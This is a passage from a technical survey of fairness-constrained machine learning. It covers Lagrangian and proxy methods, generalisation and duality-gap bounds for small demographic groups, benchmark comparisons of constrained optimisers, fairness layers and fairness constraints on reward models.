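| No constraints | 30.6 / 11.5 | 31.1 / 10.8 | 14.2 / 8.0 | 14.3 / 5.6 |
| Swap regret, last model | 30.2 / 4.1 | 31.6 / 4.8 | 14.4 / 0.7 | 14.4 / 2.2 |
| Swap regret, best model | 30.1 / 2.8 | 31.3 / 3.6 | 14.3 / −0.2 | 14.4 / 1.5 |
| Swap regret, full mixture | 29.7 / 2.6 | 32.2 / 5.5 | 14.3 / 0.5 | 14.4 / 2.9 |
| Swap regret, shrunk mixture | 31.3 / 0.0 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 14.3 / 1.8 | 14.3 / 5.6 |
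| Simple update, best model | 31.1 / −0.7 | 31.0 / −0.9 | 14.2 / −3.7 | 14.3 / −0.2 |

The simple update, which has no guarantee, produced a single model that met every limit on both test sets with hardly any increase in error. Across the paper's seven datasets, swap regret was clearly better on one but had no consistent advantage. The best model was generally as useful as the shrunk mixture, so randomisation was needed much less in these tests than in theory.

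On Adult, the shrunk mixture's test violation was no lower than that of a model trained without constraints. The constraint for black people was evaluated on only 345 training and 179 test examples. The shrunk mixture also had a higher training violation than the full one. This should not happen within a single run, and probably happened here because the paper tuned the step sizes separately for each row.

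The problem was worse with 19 constraints, most of them for individual countries, on a Google dataset of business listings. The shrunk proxy mixture met every limit in training but exceeded one by 9.0 points on test data, with an error of 19.8%. With surrogates throughout, the shrunk mixture exceeded its limits by at most 2.8 points, but its error was 25.4%.

### Guarantees for non-convex surrogates

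Later work gives a guarantee for a different compromise. Kim, Moon and colleagues, in *A Modified Proximal-Perturbed Lagrangian for Non-Convex Non-Smooth Representatives of Fairness Constraints*, use surrogates for both players but allow them to be non-convex and to have kinks, like the absolute difference between two sigmoid rates. Their method pairs each multiplier $\lambda$ with a second one, $\mu$, and sets

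$$\lambda=\mu+\rho\,(\tilde c(\theta)+u),$$

where $u\ge0$ is a slack variable. The multiplier $\lambda$ responds to the current surrogate violation at once, while $\mu$ follows $\lambda$ in steps that shrink over time. This damps the oscillation that pushes other methods towards mixtures. After $T$ steps, the average squared distance from stationarity is of order $\log T/T$, so the method can return one of its models instead of a mixture.

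The proof assumes that the multipliers stay bounded. Each model step also has to minimise an expression that contains the surrogate, which may be hard when the surrogate is not convex. The guarantee covers only the surrogate limits, so a lender still has to count approvals to find out whether the true rates comply.

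## Neural networks and finite samples

A lender trains its model on past applicants but wants the fairness limits to hold for future ones. Most of the guarantees so far cover either the training data or problems with a convex loss and convex constraints. Neural networks make the problem nonconvex, so strong duality can fail. Also, when a group has only a few people in the training data, a limit that holds for them may not hold for future applicants from that group.

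Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, define what it means for a constrained model to succeed on new people. Ordinary learning theory calls a family of models "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, comes within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable loss, with any chosen probability below 1. PACC learning, where the second C stands for "constrained", also requires that the model exceed no limit by more than $\epsilon$ on the whole population. In the weaker version, near-PACC learning, the loss may be a further $\epsilon_0$ above the optimum. This $\epsilon_0$ reflects what the network cannot represent, so more data does not reduce it. The constraints must still hold to within $\epsilon$.

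### How sampling noise can rule out the best model

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where minimising the training loss subject to constraints measured on the training data almost surely picks the wrong model, however much data there is.

The example has two candidate models, with parameters $(\theta_1,\theta_2) = (1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Half of the cases have a loss of $|\tau(\theta_1-\theta_2)|$, where $\tau$ is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. The other half have a loss of $\alpha\theta_2$, where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1/4. The expected loss is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18 = \tfrac1{16}$ for $(1,1)$ and $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac18$ for $(1,0)$.

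There are two constraints. In a sample where $\tau$ has the average $\bar\tau$, they are

$$\theta_1 \ge 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_2, \qquad \theta_2 \le 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_1.$$

In the population the average is zero, so both models satisfy both constraints and $(1,1)$ is the better choice. But in a sample, $(1,1)$ satisfies the left constraint only if $\bar\tau\le0$ and the right one only if $\bar\tau\ge0$. Since $\bar\tau$ is almost never exactly zero, one of the constraints rules out $(1,1)$, and training returns $(1,0)$, which has twice the loss. More data brings $\bar\tau$ closer to zero but doesn't make it exactly zero.

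Failure is certain only if both constraints use the same $\bar\tau$. If each had a separate sample, $(1,1)$ would pass one time in four, again regardless of the amount of data. This example contradicts a theorem in which Chamon and Ribeiro stated that constrained training on a sample succeeds whenever the family of models is PAC learnable.

Adding a small slack $\xi$ to each measured limit fixes the problem, because $(1,1)$ then passes whenever $\bar\tau$ is between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. With $\xi=0.02$, this happens with probability 51% for 100 draws of $\tau$, 97% for 1,000 and practically 100% for 10,000.

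The same repair works more generally. Suppose that, for every model, the loss and every constraint value measured on the sample are within $\zeta$ of their true values. If each constraint is given a slack of $\zeta$, the best feasible model satisfies all the relaxed constraints on the sample. Training then picks a model whose measured loss is no higher than the best feasible model's, so its true loss is at most $2\zeta$ above the optimum. Its true constraint violations are also at most $2\zeta$, with at most $\zeta$ from the slack and at most $\zeta$ from measurement error.

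### Why small groups get weaker guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues build such a slack into the reduction. For demographic parity and most common families of classifiers, the slack for a group with $n_g$ members in a dataset of $n$ people is

$$C'\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_g}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $C'$ depends on how flexible the classifiers are and on the required confidence. Their Theorem 2 then bounds the mixture's performance on the population. With high probability, its error is at most $2\nu$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ above that of the best feasible mixture. Each group's violation is at most $(1+2\nu)/B$, the optimisation error from before, plus a term of the same order as the slack.

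The accuracy guarantee improves with the size of the whole dataset, but a group's fairness guarantee improves mainly with the group's own size. Equalized odds needs even more data. If only 20 of a group's 100 members repaid their loans, the estimate of the group's true positive rate depends on only those 20.

Theorem 3 sets $\nu$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and $B$ proportional to $\sqrt n$, so that the optimisation error shrinks as fast as the sampling error in the whole dataset. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the square of the dataset size $n$.

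With many groups, the lender needs all the measurements to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Keeping that sum at 5% for the 59,048 groups from ten binary attributes requires each group's failure probability to be at most about one in 1.2 million. The table shows the resulting margins of error in percentage points.

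| Margin of error at 95% confidence | Group of 100 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One group, classifier chosen in advance | 14 | 1.4 |
| 59,048 groups, classifier chosen in advance | 27 | 2.7 |
| One group, smallest slack in Theorem 2 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 59,048 groups, smallest slack in Theorem 2 | 48 | 4.8 |

The top two rows use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. The bottom two rows leave out the small error in the overall rate and assume the least flexible classifiers possible, so real slacks would be larger. The true violation can reach about twice the slack.

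Group size affects the margin much more than the number of groups does. Increasing the number of groups from one to 59,048 at most doubles the margin, while shrinking a group from 10,000 members to 100 multiplies it by ten. For a group of 100, even the smallest margin in the table is nearly three times a tolerance of 5 points. The union bound somewhat overstates the margin for overlapping groups because their measurement errors are correlated.

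Size-weighted violations, which multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, avoid this problem. A weighted gap is an average over the whole dataset, so its error shrinks as the dataset grows, even for a tiny group. In a dataset of a million people, chance typically shifts the gap of a group of 100 by 5 percentage points but its weighted gap by 0.0005 percentage points.

However, members of such small groups get no useful protection. Keeping the group's gap within 10 points would require a limit of 0.00001 on the weighted gap, and for a group with half the population, chance alone typically shifts the weighted gap by 25 times that limit. The slack in Theorem 2 is a compromise that allows a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. This is the same as weighting gaps by the square root of group size, and it protects small groups about as well as the data can verify.

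### From the empirical dual to the population

Theorems 2 and 3 are about mixtures of classifiers and assume that the base learner finds the best classifier in every round. For a single neural network, the usual approach is to solve the empirical dual, which means choosing the multipliers that maximise the lowest Lagrangian value any network achieves on the sample. Let $\hat D^*$ be this maximum, and let $P^*$ be the lowest population loss of any network that satisfies the limits. The empirical duality gap is the difference between them. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues bounded this gap for convex losses in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (2020) and extended the bound to non-convex losses in their 2021 paper. The later proof starts with a rich space of functions, then accounts for the error from using a network and finally for the error from using a sample.

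Over a rich enough space of functions, the duality gap is zero even if the losses are not convex. For classification, Chamon and colleagues require Slater's condition and assume that no single description has positive probability among people with a given label. The space must also be "decomposable", which means that if we use one of its functions for some descriptions and another for the rest, the combined function is also in the space.

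The earlier example with two classifiers shows why this removes the gap. In that example, a coin toss between $h_1$ and $h_2$ closed the gap, and a decomposable space allows the same result without randomness. We divide the possible descriptions into two parts so that each part accounts for half of each classifier's errors and half of the approvals that classifier gives each group. Using $h_1$ on one part and $h_2$ on the other gives an error of 0.2 and no violation.

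A theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that such a division exists, in any proportion and for any finite number of averages, as long as no single description has positive probability. The achievable combinations of loss and violations therefore form a convex set, which the separation proof of strong duality requires. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis point out that the 2021 proof shows this only for the set together with its boundary. They explain how to fix the proof, and their own version covers regression under the same conditions without requiring the space itself to be convex.

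These conditions are more restrictive than they look. If the records contain only a few categorical attributes, many applicants share the same description and no function can distinguish them. The functions that close the gap may also be as erratic as the hashing rule from the previous section, which gives nearly identical people different decisions. A network that varies smoothly with its inputs can only roughly approximate such a function.

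The rich space in the theorem contains all weighted averages of networks and their limits. Suppose every function in it is within an average distance $\nu$ of some network, and a change of one unit in a prediction changes each loss by at most $M$. Replacing a function with the nearest network then changes the loss and each constraint by at most $M\nu$. If we first tighten every constraint by $M\nu$, the network will still satisfy the original constraints. Each multiplier is the rate at which the optimal loss rises as its constraint is tightened, so the tightening raises the optimal loss by at most $M\nu$ times the sum of the multipliers for the tightened problem. The replacement adds at most another $M\nu$, so the duality gap for networks is at most $M\nu$ times one plus that sum.

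Sampling adds a similar term. If the sample measures the loss and every constraint to within $\bar\zeta$, the Lagrangian is off by at most $\bar\zeta$ times one plus the sum of the multipliers. Together, these steps give

$$|P^*-\hat D^*| \le (1+\Delta)(M\nu+\bar\zeta)$$

with probability at least $1-(3m+2)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability for a single measurement and $m$ is the number of constraints.

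| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | How fast the losses change with the prediction | Smoother losses |
| $\nu$ | How far the nearest network can be from the ideal function | A larger network |
| $\bar\zeta$ | Largest sampling error in the loss or any constraint | More data from the smallest group, or a simpler network |
| $\Delta$ | Largest sum of optimal multipliers across the versions of the problem | Looser limits |

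Small errors in the constraints cause larger errors in the optimal loss when the multipliers are large. Suppose $M\nu=0.01$ and $\bar\zeta=0.02$. If the multipliers sum to 0.25, as in the lender's problem with four cells, the bound is 0.0375. If they sum to 10, the largest sum possible under demographic parity with a tolerance of 5 points when the loss is the error rate, the bound is 0.33. Chamon and colleagues conclude that scarce data is a reason to loosen the limits as well as to use a simpler model.

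The theorem also guarantees that, among the networks that minimise the empirical Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, at least one exceeds each limit by no more than that constraint's sampling error. A small group therefore doesn't weaken the fairness guarantee for a large one, but it does weaken the guarantee for the loss, because $\bar\zeta$ is the largest sampling error and $\Delta$ multiplies it. Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues avoids this by giving small groups more slack.

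The sampling term is the main weakness for large networks. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for $\zeta$ based on the VC dimension. For the approval rates of a linear classifier with ten features, at 95% confidence, it bounds the error at 80 percentage points in a group of 100, 11 in a group of 10,000 and 1.3 in a group of a million. For a network with a VC dimension of a million, a group needs more than 17 million members before the bound falls below 100 points. Such worst-case bounds usually overstate the error greatly, so they are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a network's violations.

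For approval rates, the bound covers only smooth surrogates such as the sigmoid, because jumps in the true rates make $M$ infinite.

### When one trained network is enough

The guarantee that some minimiser nearly satisfies the limits does not identify which one. In the two-classifier example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but only $h_2$ is feasible. For the last network from a run, Chamon and colleagues prove only that the value of the Lagrangian is close to $P^*$. Their bound on violations applies to a random mixture of the networks from all rounds.

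In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a small network on COMPAS with constraints on how much its predictions could change if a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations, and it violated each of the constraints except one in 30% to 45% of iterations. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually produce a network that violates at least one constraint.

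They also prove that the violations are small if the network is rich enough. Let $\phi^*$ be the best feasible function in the rich space. Any network $\theta$ that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$ satisfies

$$\max_j |c_j(\theta)-c_j(\phi^*)| \le K\sqrt{m\,\nu\,\big(1+\textstyle\sum_j\lambda_j^*\big)}.$$

This theorem needs stronger assumptions than zero duality gap. The loss must be strongly convex in the predictions, though it need not be in the network's parameters, and the constraints must be convex in the predictions. The Lagrangian then has only one minimiser in the rich space for any given multipliers, so a tie like that between $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot occur. A network close to this minimiser also has constraint values close to the minimiser's. Because of the square root, $\nu$ must be one quarter as large to halve the bound.

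The constant $K$ grows as the constraints become closer to redundant, and is infinite if the gradient of one constraint is a combination of the gradients of the others. As with the sufficient condition for the hinge penalty, overlapping groups can easily cause this, for example if a lender caps the average loss for women and for every intersectional subgroup of women. Elenter and colleagues suggest that another condition could replace the requirement that no gradient be a combination of the others, but they leave that to future work, along with the effect of sampling error.

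In the COMPAS experiment, the last network from training had about the same accuracy and constraint violations as a random mixture of networks from the same run. More expressive networks also had smaller violations, by up to a factor of ten. These results support using a single network, at least with a handful of constraints on how predictions change when an attribute changes. The experiment did not include constraints on group rates.

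### Exact equality

Exact demographic parity leaves no slack, so Slater's condition fails and the bounds above do not apply. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, derive a bound for this case. The multipliers can be negative, since a group's rate can miss its target in either direction. Their bound replaces the slack condition with a requirement that networks can produce every small combination of constraint values, positive or negative.

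This requirement can fail even with only two groups. If the approval rate for women is above the overall rate, the rate for men must be below it, so the two gaps can never both be positive. Dropping the constraint for men solves the problem without changing which models qualify. The same approach works for overlapping groups. With ten binary attributes, exact parity for all but one of the 1,024 full intersections implies exact parity for all 59,048 groups, so 1,023 constraints are enough.

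The new bound has the same kinds of terms as before, plus one for how far a nearly feasible network's parameters may have to move to make it exactly feasible. With an inequality, we could tighten the limit by $M\nu$ to guarantee that the nearby network still satisfied it. An equality can't be tightened this way, so a network close to the ideal function will generally violate it slightly. Correcting this could require a large change in the parameters, and the paper gives no general way to calculate how large.

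Barthakur and Chamon tested exact parity on ten random splits of COMPAS, using sigmoid functions in place of the true rates. Exact parity left a difference between the highest and lowest group rates about as small as a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points did, and the multipliers were indistinguishable. A tolerance of 1 point left a noticeably larger difference. Requiring exact parity means the lender doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but in this test it did no better than a very small tolerance.

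They also trained models to give every group a specific rate of positive predictions. Targets of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same answer. Intermediate targets worked well, and at 50% the test accuracy was the same as under ordinary demographic parity.

### What training actually finds

The algorithms behind these results assume that training comes within some $\rho$ of the Lagrangian's minimum for any multipliers. Chamon, Ribeiro and their co-authors justify this assumption by pointing out that gradient descent usually trains large networks well. But a lender has no practical way to measure $\rho$, because it does not know the minimum.

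Even a small $\rho$ can matter, because the bound on the constraint error in Elenter and colleagues' result for approximate training grows with the square root of $\rho$. If training stops 0.01 above the minimum, this term alone allows the constraint values to be off by 0.28, even if the dual function's curvature constants both equal 1. In experiments, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the full minimisation with single gradient steps. The resulting models still met their limits closely, which is encouraging, although no theorem in the paper covers this case.

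An image-classification experiment by Chamon and colleagues shows that a network's final behavior can depend on the path of training. They trained a network with a constraint on its loss on slightly altered images, then removed the constraint and continued training on the ordinary loss. The final network was more robust to these alterations than one trained on the ordinary loss from a random start. Either training does not always reach the minimum, or there are several minima with different properties. In both cases, the multipliers alone do not determine how well a network satisfies its constraints.

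Very flexible networks can also make constraints on error rates ineffective. If a network fits every training label perfectly, its training error is zero in every group, so it meets any cap on group error and satisfies equalized odds exactly on the training data. The multipliers then fall to zero or never rise, but on new people the network may still make far more mistakes for one group than for another. To detect this, the lender has to measure violations on people outside the training data. A perfect fit can still violate demographic parity on the training data, because it reproduces any difference between the groups' recorded outcomes.

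Multipliers can still be informative after a perfect fit if the objective is something other than the loss. Barthakur and Chamon trained an image classifier to have the smallest possible parameters while fitting each of 100 classes exactly. Classes with larger multipliers tended to have higher test errors, with a correlation of 0.89. Overall test accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. If the same pattern held for groups of people, a lender could use the multipliers to predict which groups its model will serve badly.

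An experiment on the Adult data also gives some direct evidence about new people. Chamon and Ribeiro found that changing a person's recorded gender changed an unconstrained small network's prediction for about 8% of the test set. When they trained the network with a separate constraint for each training example, the predictions for more than 99% of the test set did not depend on gender. The 20% of training examples with the largest multipliers included unusually many non-white, foreign-born and married people, so the gender constraint was hardest to satisfy for people with particular combinations of other attributes.

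Chamon and colleagues trained a logistic model on COMPAS, limiting the rate of predicted reoffending in each of four racial groups to at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, the excess for African-Americans fell from 13.8 points to 1.5, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The remaining half-point violation is well within sampling error. The predicted rate for white defendants rose from 24.1% to 39.8%, and the model missed more African-Americans who did reoffend and fewer white people who did. The four groups were disjoint, so the test does not show whether limits on small intersections of groups would also hold for new people.

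## How the methods compare in experiments

Most experiments so far test one method against one or two baselines, but Kliachkin and colleagues ran four methods on the same tasks: an augmented Lagrangian method (ALM), its smoothed version SSL-ALM, a switching method and Stochastic Ghost. They used US Census data to train a small neural network with two hidden layers to predict whether a person earns over $50,000.

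The first task uses data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups. In the data, 30.8% of the white people and 20.7% of the non-white people earn that much. Race is not an input to the network. The constraint allows the two groups' average logistic losses to differ by at most 0.005. The baselines are ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SGD with a penalty from the Fairret software library on the difference in accuracy. Each method ran ten times on a laptop.

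### How Stochastic Ghost takes a step

Facchinei and Kungurtsev proposed Stochastic Ghost in 2023. It approximates the loss and every constraint by linear functions around the current model, then solves a small optimisation problem for the direction $d$ of the next step:

$$\min_d\ \nabla F(\theta)^\top d+\frac{\tau}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(\theta)+\nabla c_j(\theta)^\top d\le\kappa \ \text{ for every } j,$$

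with a cap on the size of each entry of $d$. The number $\kappa$ loosens the limits when no permitted step could meet them all, so the problem always has a solution. Unlike a switching step, this step takes every constraint into account at once, but the problem has one row per constraint and would be slow to solve with thousands of groups.

The solution computed from a minibatch is biased because it is not a simple average over the people in the batch. To remove the bias, the method draws a random whole number $N$ and solves the problem four times: on a batch of $2^{N+1}$ people, on each half of that batch, and on one separate person. It subtracts the average of the two half-batch solutions from the full-batch solution, divides the difference by the probability of drawing that $N$, and adds the one-person solution. On average, the result equals the solution for a very large batch.

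Individual steps can still have large errors. With the benchmark's settings, 40% of steps use a batch of two people, and 1% use a batch of 1,024 or more. This probably helps explain why Stochastic Ghost's loss and constraint values fluctuated more than those of the other methods.

### Results with two groups

The table gives averages on the Oklahoma test data. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Error | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Score distance |
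|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.183 |
| SGD with Fairret penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| ALM | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.170 |
| Switching | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.161 |

Independence measures departures from demographic parity. In the paper's formula, it is the average distance between each group's positive prediction rate and the mean of those rates. For two groups, this is half the gap between their rates. Separation does the same for equalized odds, and sufficiency for predictive parity. The last column measures how far apart the two groups' distributions of predicted scores are.

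ALM reduced the gap in positive predictions the most, but its error was 3.5 percentage points higher than SGD's. This is a large increase, since predicting a low income for everyone would eliminate the gap with an error between 20.7% and 30.8%. ALM's sufficiency measure was slightly better than SGD's in training but more than three times as high on the test data. SSL-ALM improved all three fairness measures with a smaller increase in error. Kliachkin and colleagues consider these two methods the best compromise, but SSL-ALM is the safer choice on this evidence.

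### Equal losses, unequal rates

The switching method met the loss constraint better than any other method, yet its gap in positive predictions was about the same as with unconstrained SGD. Kliachkin and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of this. When discussing the optimisation, they write that switching satisfied the constraint best but reduced the loss less than the other methods. When discussing fairness, they attribute its similarity to SGD to settings that favoured the loss over the constraint.

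Their tuning results support the first account. On validation data, the settings chosen for the switching method had a loss of 0.567 and a violation of 0.003, compared with 0.406 and 0.020 for SGD. None of the 12 step-size combinations they tried both satisfied the constraint and reduced the loss as far as the other methods did. With Polyak's step size for both kinds of step, the loss was 0.681, barely below its starting value of about 0.7.

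The likely explanation is that the switching method's predicted probabilities cluster in the middle of the range. A prediction of 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69 whether the true label is 0 or 1, so a model whose predictions are all near 50% has nearly equal losses in every group. For example, if a model is right about 80% of one group and 75% of another, and all its predicted probabilities are 90% or 10%, the groups' losses differ by 0.11, far above the limit. Changing the probabilities to 52% and 48% reduces the difference to 0.004, which meets the limit, without changing any decision or any group's rate.

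This would also explain why the switching method's error is close to SGD's despite its much higher loss, and why its score distance is only a tenth of SGD's. The surrogate is therefore at least part of the cause, because a model can satisfy it without changing any decisions. The optimiser also contributed, because a model with a low loss could not have kept its probabilities so close to 50%. Running the same methods with a limit on sigmoid rates would help separate the two causes.

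### Fixed penalties or constraints?

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should specify constraints instead of adding a fixed-weight penalty to the loss. One reason is that the penalty may not produce the solution at any weight. In the earlier example with two classifiers, no weight yields the even mixture.

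Tuning is the more practical issue, and the benchmark's second task provides some evidence on it. The task uses data from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status, and requires each group's loss to be within 0.05 of the mean of the five group losses. With no fairness term, the losses for widowed, divorced and never-married people all fell outside this range. The next table gives validation results for several penalty weights and for each constrained method at the settings the appendix reports as best.

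| Training | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Switching | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.587 | 0.007 |

With a weight of 0.4, the penalty had the lowest loss of any approach that practically met the limits. Kliachkin and colleagues say it performed comparably to the constrained methods, although on the test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people. One could fairly argue from this that a well-tuned weight works as well as a constraint.

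However, finding that weight takes several training runs, and the loss is sensitive to small changes in it. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the loss by 0.075. In Oklahoma, raising the Fairret weight from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.539. For SSL-ALM, all four combinations of step sizes met the limits almost exactly, and their losses differed by at most 0.012. The switching method was harder to tune, with losses from 0.499 to 0.631 over nine settings. The benchmark therefore supports using constraints, and SSL-ALM in particular, for easier tuning rather than better models.

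The penalty in the Virginia task also has no tolerance, so it penalises a gap of 0.01 even though the limit permits 0.05. Raising the weight enough for the worst group therefore also raises the penalty on groups that already comply. A single shared weight may be adequate for five groups, but it is less likely to suit thousands that need very different multipliers.

The benchmark doesn't test the methods on many overlapping groups. Its software can define billions of groups, but the reported runs use either two or five, and nobody belongs to more than one group. None of the methods has a convergence guarantee that covers the neural networks in these tests.

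### Fairness layers

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to the network that replaces the scores for a whole batch of people with the closest scores that meet the fairness constraints. Suppose a batch has 150 men with a mean score of 1.0 and 50 women with a mean score of 0.2, and the means must be equal. The layer lowers each man's score by 0.2 and raises each woman's by 0.6, so both means become 0.8.

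During training, gradients pass through this adjustment. The layer removes the part of each gradient that would change the gap, so the rest of the network learns to predict well given the correction. A simpler alternative, projection, trains the network without constraints and applies the same correction afterwards.

Troxell and colleagues compared the two methods against penalties on two collections of face photographs. On CelebA (over 200,000 images), the model predicts whether someone is smiling. On FairFace (over 100,000 images), it predicts whether someone is over 30, and the limits cover 14 groups that combine race and gender. The mean scores had to agree to within 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace. The table gives accuracy for two of the five networks tested, an image transformer called Swin-T and a convolutional network trained from scratch.

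| Method | CelebA, Swin-T | CelebA, convolutional | FairFace, Swin-T | FairFace, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 91.8% | 81.4% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Projection | 88.8% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Tuned penalty | 50.1% | 50.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

All the methods satisfied the limits. The penalty method's accuracy was almost identical for all five networks, which suggests that these models made the same prediction for nearly everyone. The tuning procedure chose the smallest penalty weight that met the limits, but even that weight was so large that the penalty dominated the classification loss. With limits ten times looser, the penalty method's accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 70.5% on CelebA but stayed at 55.1% on FairFace.

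Fixed penalties did badly in these experiments, but the results don't show that fairness layers outperform constrained training in general. The penalty was squared, so it needs a very large weight to meet such tight limits, and no baseline adjusted its multipliers during training. The layer and the projection also use each person's group when making a prediction, while a penalised network must infer any group information from the photograph. All the methods constrain mean scores, not rates.

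The gain over projection from training through the layer is more convincing because both methods apply the same correction. It was usually 2% to 5%, and smaller for the convolutional network. A separate test on 2,102 small-business loans limited the gap in mean scores for two attributes, whether a business was rural and whether it was new. Over 25 random splits of the data, the layer's area under the ROC curve averaged 1.46% higher than projection's. Troxell and colleagues left the tuned penalty out of this test because small increases in its weight often made the model predict the same outcome for every applicant.

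Another experiment used ten overlapping groups, defined by five binary attributes of 1,200 employees, including age, gender and managerial status. The model estimated wages, and its average error had to be almost zero in every group. A penalty weight of 1 satisfied one of the ten limits, and a weight of 10 satisfied nine. A weight of 100 satisfied all ten, but its mean squared error was 12% higher than with the layer. This test measures how well the model fits known wages, because the layer needs the true wages to compute its correction.

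A layer's correction depends on everyone in the batch, so the same applicant can get different scores in different batches. Small batches also reduce accuracy. On FairFace, one network's accuracy fell from 77% with batches of 256 people to 58–59% with batches of 14. A batch of 14 contains only one person from each group, so forcing the group means to agree makes everyone's score nearly the same. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues offer a version that carries a multiplier from one batch to the next and limits the average violation over many batches. With thousands of intersections, however, most batches would contain nobody from most groups.

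### Reward models for language models

Choi and colleagues apply fairness constraints to reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The constraints require the reward model to assign a similar average probability to the person's choice across demographic groups.

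Choi and colleagues' training method, FARO, alternates between updating the reward model and updating the multipliers. They describe it as a proxy-Lagrangian method, but as written, both updates use the same smooth probabilities, so the multipliers never respond to true rates. Their fairness guarantee applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all rounds, and averaging parameters this way is not generally sound for neural networks.

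The experiments used reward models trained from three small language models on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences with demographic information. Each reward model then chose answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for stereotyping. The table gives the bias scores on questions that do not contain enough information to answer. The columns for FARO correspond to three constraints: demographic parity, equalized odds, and parity among people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the response, such as age.

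| Language model | Original | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, parity within an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case. Under demographic parity, accuracy on these questions rose by 4.4 percentage points for Phi-3 and changed by less than one point for the other two models. In another test, the reward model picked one of ten responses to prompts that mention people's identities, and a separate model rated the toxicity of the chosen response. For Gemma, the chosen responses were 19% to 46% as toxic as responses sampled directly, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two models, the constraints changed this percentage by at most eight points.

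The BBQ comparison uses the original language models as its baseline, not reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. A smaller test on census employment data is easier to interpret. The demographic parity constraint reduced the largest gap from 3.7 points to 0.7, while adjusting an unconstrained classifier after training reduced it to 2.6. Accuracy was similar in all three cases.

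### Experiments with hundreds of groups or more

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests fairness penalties on up to 285 intersections. Its version of Adult has 228 groups with an average of 20 training examples each, of which about five have the true label 1. A true positive rate near 50%, estimated from five people, has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so training to equalise such rates mostly fits noise.

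The proposed method, SAFER, penalises only the part of each gap that is too large to be explained by chance. For example, if a group's gap is 12 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 21 points, the gap has a "significant excess" of 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. During training, SAFER replaces the intervals with a smooth statistical test and adds a small penalty that applies even to non-significant gaps.

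The experiments compare true positive rates using at least ten random splits of each dataset. The next table gives each method's lowest log loss (average logistic loss) among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess on test data. A dash means no setting achieved this.

| Dataset | Groups | SAFER | Squared penalty | Better Fairret penalty | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
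| Adult | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 | – |
| COMPAS | about 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 | – |
| German credit | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 | – |
| Taiwan credit | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 | 0.626 |
| Census health coverage | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 | 0.654 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on every dataset, but the margin was small except on Adult. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER, because it was designed to reduce significant excess, the measure used here. Log loss also heavily penalises exponentiated gradient, the reductions algorithm, because its mixtures give crude probabilities.

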